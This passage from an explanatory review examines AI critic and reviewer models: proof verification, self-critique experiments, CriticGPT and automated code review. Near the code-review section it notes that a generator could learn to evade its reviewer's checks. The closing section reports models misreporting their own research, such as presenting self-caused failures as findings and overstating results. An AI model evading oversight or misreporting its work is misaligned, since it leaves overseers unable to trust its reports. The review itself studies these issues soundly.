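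Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the larger model. The larger model wrote eight answers to each question, the small critic commented on each one, and the larger model revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was right and the critique passed a check for relevance and usefulness. They then trained the larger model to give the same word probabilities without the critique as it did with it. They repeated this with fresh answers so that the critiques would match the model's mistakes as those changed.

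Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A second experiment paired a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. The larger model's accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method relied on known correct answers to discard bad critiques, so the results don't show that a small critic can supervise a larger model when nobody knows the answers.

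### Small models as judges of proofs

A capable refiner can ignore a critic's bad advice and fix errors that the critic missed. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* by scoring only the critics' verdicts. They compared four open critics (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, and two Qwen3.5 models with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters) with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of model-written olympiad proofs that experts had graded.

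Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. Naik and colleagues describe this gap as small, but the average of the false positive and false negative rates was 23.4% for the Qwen model, nearly twice Gemini's 12.3%.

Nearly all of the difference came from flawed proofs. The smaller models' average flaw detection rate was 13.3 points lower than that of the two commercial models, while the two groups' rates of wrongly rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (The paper counts flawed proofs as "positive", so it reports the first gap as a difference in false negatives.) The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent, meaning they less often gave the same verdict three times on the same proof.

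Prompt wording could matter more than the choice of model. Asking for strict step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

Naik and colleagues found that critics commonly let errors through by repeating the proof's faulty reasoning and approving it, or by supplying a missing argument themselves and then judging the proof complete. One of the researchers' prompts uses the second habit by asking the critic to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs.

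They developed the prompts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which revised them repeatedly to help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had already marked these errors with the help of correct solutions and grading guides. For all but three of the proofs, at least one of the 12 final prompts led gpt-oss-120b to the right error. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108.

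The researchers conclude that small models already have much of the ability they need and that better prompts can bring it out. The evidence for this is weaker for Qwen3.5-35B. With the same 12 prompts, it found errors in 90 of the 140 proofs, and about 85% of those, or about 76 proofs, matched the marked errors, even though one success in 12 attempts was enough.

### Combining several prompts

Some of the 12 prompts made gpt-oss-120b reject over a third of sound proofs. Claude Code therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts with high balanced accuracy. The resulting system makes 12 calls to the critic. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven use different specialized prompts. One of these checks whether the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses, and another checks whether it proves exactly what the problem asked. The system accepts a proof if at least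 eight calls accept it.

This ensemble raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and their consistency by up to 15.9%, according to the paper's summary. On ProofBench, one of the three sets of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B went from 75.5% to 85.2%, a slightly larger gain than the stated maximum, and overtook both commercial models. Variety was important, since repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the ensemble. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

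Voting could not catch the errors that most of the prompts missed. On the proof set that supplied the tuning examples, the gpt-oss-120b ensemble still accepted 14% of flawed proofs.

On that set the ensemble matched Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting, but GPT-5.2 at its high setting accepted only 5% of flawed proofs. The comparison is uneven because the ensemble used 12 calls per proof and the commercial models used one. Naik and colleagues ran the ensemble only on the open models, so they could not tell whether the larger models would have outperformed the small ones again if given the same method.

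### Does the content of a critique matter?

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the smallest critic was better than no critic, but this doesn't prove that the refiner used what the critic wrote. A critique may help by pointing out a flaw, or it may only prompt the refiner to try again. If it is only a prompt, almost any critique would do, and the critic's size would hardly matter.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes an early test of this, in which GPT-4 attempted four kinds of puzzle whose answers a program can check. The puzzles were combining four numbers to make 24, coloring a graph so that no connected points match, planning how to stack blocks (Blocksworld), and Blocksworld with its terms disguised. In one version of the test, the program reported only that an answer was wrong, and in another it also named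 the first error. Both versions ran for up to 15 rounds. In a third version, GPT-4 simply answered the original question up to 15 times, and the program picked out any correct answer.

| Puzzle | One answer | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
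| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Naming the error helped substantially only in Blocksworld. On the other puzzles, most of the gain came from having more attempts and a program that could reliably identify a correct one. When GPT-4 replaced the program as the critic, results were worse than with a single answer on every puzzle except Blocksworld.

Later work confirms that models can improve when told only that an answer is wrong. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), models given only this feedback solved some problems that they had failed in four attempts. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training in which the only feedback was a phrase such as "Let's try again" after each wrong answer, which raised accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. In both cases, though, the feedback depended on access to the right answer. A small critic has to identify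 wrong answers without it, and Naik and colleagues' results show that smaller models are worse at this.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran a more direct test on writing tasks, which have no single right answer. Qwen3-8B revised the same first drafts with different kinds of feedback, and a model scored the results out of 100:

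| Feedback | Gain over the first draft |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b's critique of the draft | 1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of the draft | 2.78 |

The trained critic had 8 billion parameters. The content of its critiques mattered, because they stopped helping when the researchers attached them to the wrong drafts. But Qwen3-8B, revising with no feedback, still achieved about two-thirds of the gain seen with gpt-oss-120b, an untrained critic 15 times as large. Saunders and colleagues found much the same with summaries in 2022.

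Scores like these may understate the value of a critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that feedback led models to make more changes to content and fewer to style, while the model judging the revisions favored style changes.

A critic is most likely to help when it has information the generator lacks. *Seq@K* (2026) tests models on tasks with a list of grading criteria. Critics that hadn't seen the list helped the generator meet about as many of the criteria it had missed as fresh attempts did, and critics that had seen it helped much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from being told only that its code had failed, because it could find the cause itself, but two other models gained little from this.

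The content of the feedback also mattered in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which tested agents on shopping and science tasks. Given eight tries either way, agents improved more when they revised an attempt using a critic's feedback than when they made a new attempt.

Easy tests can hide such differences. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained one copy of a model on specific critiques, a second on critiques of unrelated problems, and a third on a fixed sentence saying that the answer was wrong. They scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on school arithmetic. The original model already scored 85.3%, so the test left almost no room for a good critique to help.

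### When a larger critic helps

Kim and colleagues also separated the effects of the critic's size and the refiner's size. They first gave the same refiner critiques from a small and a large critic, and then gave the same critique to a small and a large refiner. The larger models had 32 billion parameters (Qwen3) or 70 billion (Llama). The table gives the change in the final score on a 10-point scale:

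| Original refiner | Effect of replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with the larger model | Effect of replacing the refiner with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.06 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.13 | +0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.15 | +0.32 |

A model rated the larger critics' critiques as better, but the refiners couldn't always use them. For one martial-arts story, the 8-billion-parameter critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a rival, and the refiner, Qwen3-8B, made most of them. The 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives and the ending, but Qwen3-8B adopted only scattered pieces of it. The larger refiners' advantage is harder to interpret, since a 32-billion-parameter model would probably improve a small model's story without any critique.

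*RefineBench* (2025) found that smaller open models could not improve their answers to difficult questions even with guidance, so a weak enough model may gain nothing from good advice.

The strongest evidence that the critic's size matters comes from mathematics. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, trained critics on about 76,000 solutions with step-by-step feedback, most of it from GPT-4o. They also gave the generator, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, about 8,000 examples of how to revise a solution in response to a critique. These are its scores after one revision:

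| Help for the generator | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 17.2% |
| Training to revise without a critique | 60.1% | 24.2% |
| Critic with 8 billion parameters | 63.3% | 24.3% |
| Critic with 70 billion parameters | 76.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 79.5% | 40.0% |

On competition mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter critic added almost nothing beyond what the generator had gained by learning to revise alone, while the 70-billion-parameter critic added nearly 10 points more. A critic of the generator's own size may mainly prompt it to try again, while a much larger one can supply a correction the generator would not have found. These models are old, but the result suggests that a critic's size matters.

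The critic's larger size relative to the refiner doesn't fully explain why Xi and colleagues' results differ from those of the 2026 studies, because Kim and colleagues also tested critics larger than the refiner and saw only small gains. Xi and colleagues' refiner had practiced using critiques, and each problem had one right answer, so a single correction could turn a failure into a success. Advice on a story rarely makes that much difference.

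Xi and colleagues also found that a critic with 3 billion parameters improved the scores of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The larger models improved only slightly on school arithmetic, but even the largest improved significantly on competition mathematics. The gains were greater when the critic was given only answers known to be wrong, which suggests that the small critic was weak partly because it had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

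That weakness is easier to see without a refiner. Zhou and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter critic nearly matched GPT-4o as a filter only where neither helped much. A small critic is therefore a safer choice when software tests or some other check can determine whether an answer is wrong, and the generator is strong enough to discard bad advice.

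## Observations of critic models in use

Developers also run critics on real work, where nobody has planted the flaws or knows how many there are. Their reports show how often people act on critiques and what the critiques cost. They rarely isolate the effect of model size, because developers usually change the training, tools and prompt as well when they release a new critic, and often don't disclose its size.

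### CriticGPT on answers rated "flawless"

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data. They took a large number of answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" and sampled one critique of each, without the search procedure. Most of the answers were not code, although CriticGPT had been trained to review code. When a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test, a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing critiques and gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

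The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. The difference may therefore reflect both CriticGPT picking out worse answers and its critiques helping contractors see what was wrong with them. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to re-rate the flagged answers without the critiques. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because a false critique convinced them.

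The number of additional problems a critic finds also depends on how often it flags an answer. If CriticGPT had flagged 25 of every 100 "flawless" answers, contractors would have confirmed six serious problems. A second contractor re-reading all 100 would also have found six, but with four times as much reading. If CriticGPT had flagged 50, contractors would have confirmed 12. Either way, about three-quarters of the flagged answers would have had no confirmed serious problem. The team could do better by starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest, which were more likely to identify a real problem and less likely to describe one that didn't exist.

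McAleese and colleagues also watched contractors review code with and without CriticGPT's help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. This was mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries. When the researchers filled in CriticGPT's comments beforehand, contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often added their own. The critic therefore largely determined which problems the final review covered.

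OpenAI wanted critics to help train better assistants, but the team didn't test whether they do, because of the cost of the extra training runs. The team assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but warned that a critic could also introduce its own consistent biases into the ratings.

### Automated code review

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes CriticGPT's successor, a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer can search a project's entire code and run programs. By late 2025 it reviewed every pull request (a proposed code change) inside OpenAI, and in October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

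Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system, which the company was offering as a preview by spring 2026. Several agents look for bugs at the same time, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. In one case the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer who wrote the change said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

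The two companies report different measures:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments on those pull requests that led to a code change | 46% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments on human-written pull requests that led to a code change | 53% |
| Anthropic | Pull requests with substantive review comments, before the system | 16% |
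| Anthropic | Pull requests with substantive review comments, with the system | 54% |
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |

Neither company's figures give a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's 1% counts only findings that an engineer marked as wrong, so it leaves out wrong findings that engineers ignored. About half of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer led to no change, but some of those were probably correct and not worth acting on. An author may also change the code because of a mistaken comment. The true rate could be far above 1% and well below 50%.

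The rise from 16% to 54% doesn't compare two critic models either, because ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* describes the earlier comments as coming from human reviewers. Anthropic's engineers had tripled their code output in a year, and many pull requests were getting only a quick look. The increase may therefore reflect reviewers' lack of time as well as the quality of the new system.

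Anthropic's system found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, and 0.5 in those that changed fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 changed lines in the large pull requests and more than 10 in the small ones. The reviewer may miss more when it has more code to read. Large changes may also contain more routine code, with fewer bugs. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

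### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer that reports every possible problem will catch more bugs, but engineers may stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues express the tradeoff as the expected value of showing a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, the lost trust from a false alarm is as bad as losing another 10 minutes, and catching a real bug saves an hour. The comment is worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right (15/70). A style comment that saves only 5 minutes would break even only if it were certain to be right.

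OpenAI therefore set its reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. It makes the opposite choice for critics that score code during training, where a false alarm doesn't waste an engineer's time. So the share of bugs a deployed reviewer catches depends partly on a product decision, and the same model might catch more with different instructions.

This also makes comment rates hard to compare over time. If generators write fewer bugs, a critic that has not improved should comment less often, because each possible comment is less likely to be right. A falling comment rate could mean that the code has improved, that the critic is missing subtler bugs, or that the developer has raised the threshold for commenting.

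### Successive reviewers and their tools

OpenAI compared versions of its code reviewer by having people judge their comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which had extra training in code review, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. A later version, GPT-5.1-Codex, found more real bugs and made fewer spurious comments than GPT-5 with access to the whole project.

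Each newer reviewer was better, but these comparisons don't show that a larger reviewer would be better. The first improvement came from giving the same model better tools, and the next came at least partly from critique training. GPT-5.1-Codex may differ from GPT-5 in size, training or both, and Trębacz and colleagues don't give either model's size.

They also varied the amount of computation the reviewer could use, and measured how many known bugs it found in OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had spent writing the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. This supports the argument that checking takes less work than generating, at least for code, where the reviewer can test a specific suspicion without redoing the whole task.

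The set of known bugs makes the reviewer look better than it is, though. An earlier OpenAI review model found the bugs and people then confirmed them, so the test left out any bugs that model missed. A newer model from the same company may miss many of the same ones. The test also couldn't count new bugs that the reviewer found with more time, because nobody had checked whether they were real.

Anthropic's code reviews take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average, with larger changes costing more. Anthropic doesn't compare this with the cost of writing the code. At these prices, a company with 100 pull requests a day would pay around $2,000 a day. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted this was practical for teams that make many changes.

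### Code written by models and by people

The Codex reviewer seems to be less effective on code that Codex wrote. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on that code, compared with 53% for human-written code. It also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code at every level of computation, and its performance on that code fell faster as the researchers reduced computation.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own kinds of mistakes. Alternatively, Codex may make mistakes that any reviewer would struggle to find. As in the self-critique experiments, telling these explanations apart would require a reviewer from another model family. People may also give Codex different kinds of tasks from the ones they do themselves, and may respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

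Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer "similarly effective" on both kinds of code and see no sign that oversight is weakening. But they note that the generator and the reviewer will improve together, and that the generator could learn to avoid the reviewer's checks. They can't measure this directly, so they track how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in each kind of code. This measure could miss the most important change, an increase in bugs the reviewer doesn't detect, because the reviewer's comments would look just as useful.

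The best evidence that a critic model works would be fewer bugs in finished software. OpenAI reports that fewer of its accepted code changes later needed repairs, but it gives no figures and had no comparison group. Its engineers may also have changed other habits over the same period.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

A strong model can also expose flaws in human work without being asked for a critique. Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 physics problems and at first marked several of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions to all but one of these. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra had missed only that one problem.

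Astra had only solved the problems, so when its answer differed from an expert's, the experts had to find out which was wrong. Such disagreements are useful only if the model is usually right. If four of the experts' original solutions were wrong, Astra would have disagreed with the originals on five problems, and four of those disagreements (80%) would have revealed an expert's mistake. GLM 5.3, an open model, got 29 of the 50 problems wrong even by the corrected solutions. It would have disagreed with the originals on about 30, and only about one in eight of those disagreements would have revealed an expert's mistake, so an expert would soon have stopped checking them.

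Getting better at solving problems can therefore make a model a more useful critic, even without critique training. But this test can't show how much of the difference comes from size, because the two models come from different companies, ran with different software tools, and attempted each problem only once.

Checking disagreements also can't reveal errors that the model and the expert share. Such errors are a real possibility here because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems. Astra also wrongly rejected two problems as impossible to solve in a second run without web search.

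### Models judging their own research

Unlike physics calculations, much work has no definite answer, and a model doing such work can overlook flaws in its own results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to planning experiments, and each model had one attempt without human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees.

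In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra noticed the missing answers but not that its setup caused them. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it had spotted something unusual.

Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's chart style and asked to make a chart in it. Its chart included too much information, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. A model that doesn't recognize clutter as a flaw when designing a chart probably won't object to it when reviewing one. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's work, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

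Models may also overstate what their research has achieved. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye answer their title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They could check the models' results against the published technique, but most new research has no such independent standard.
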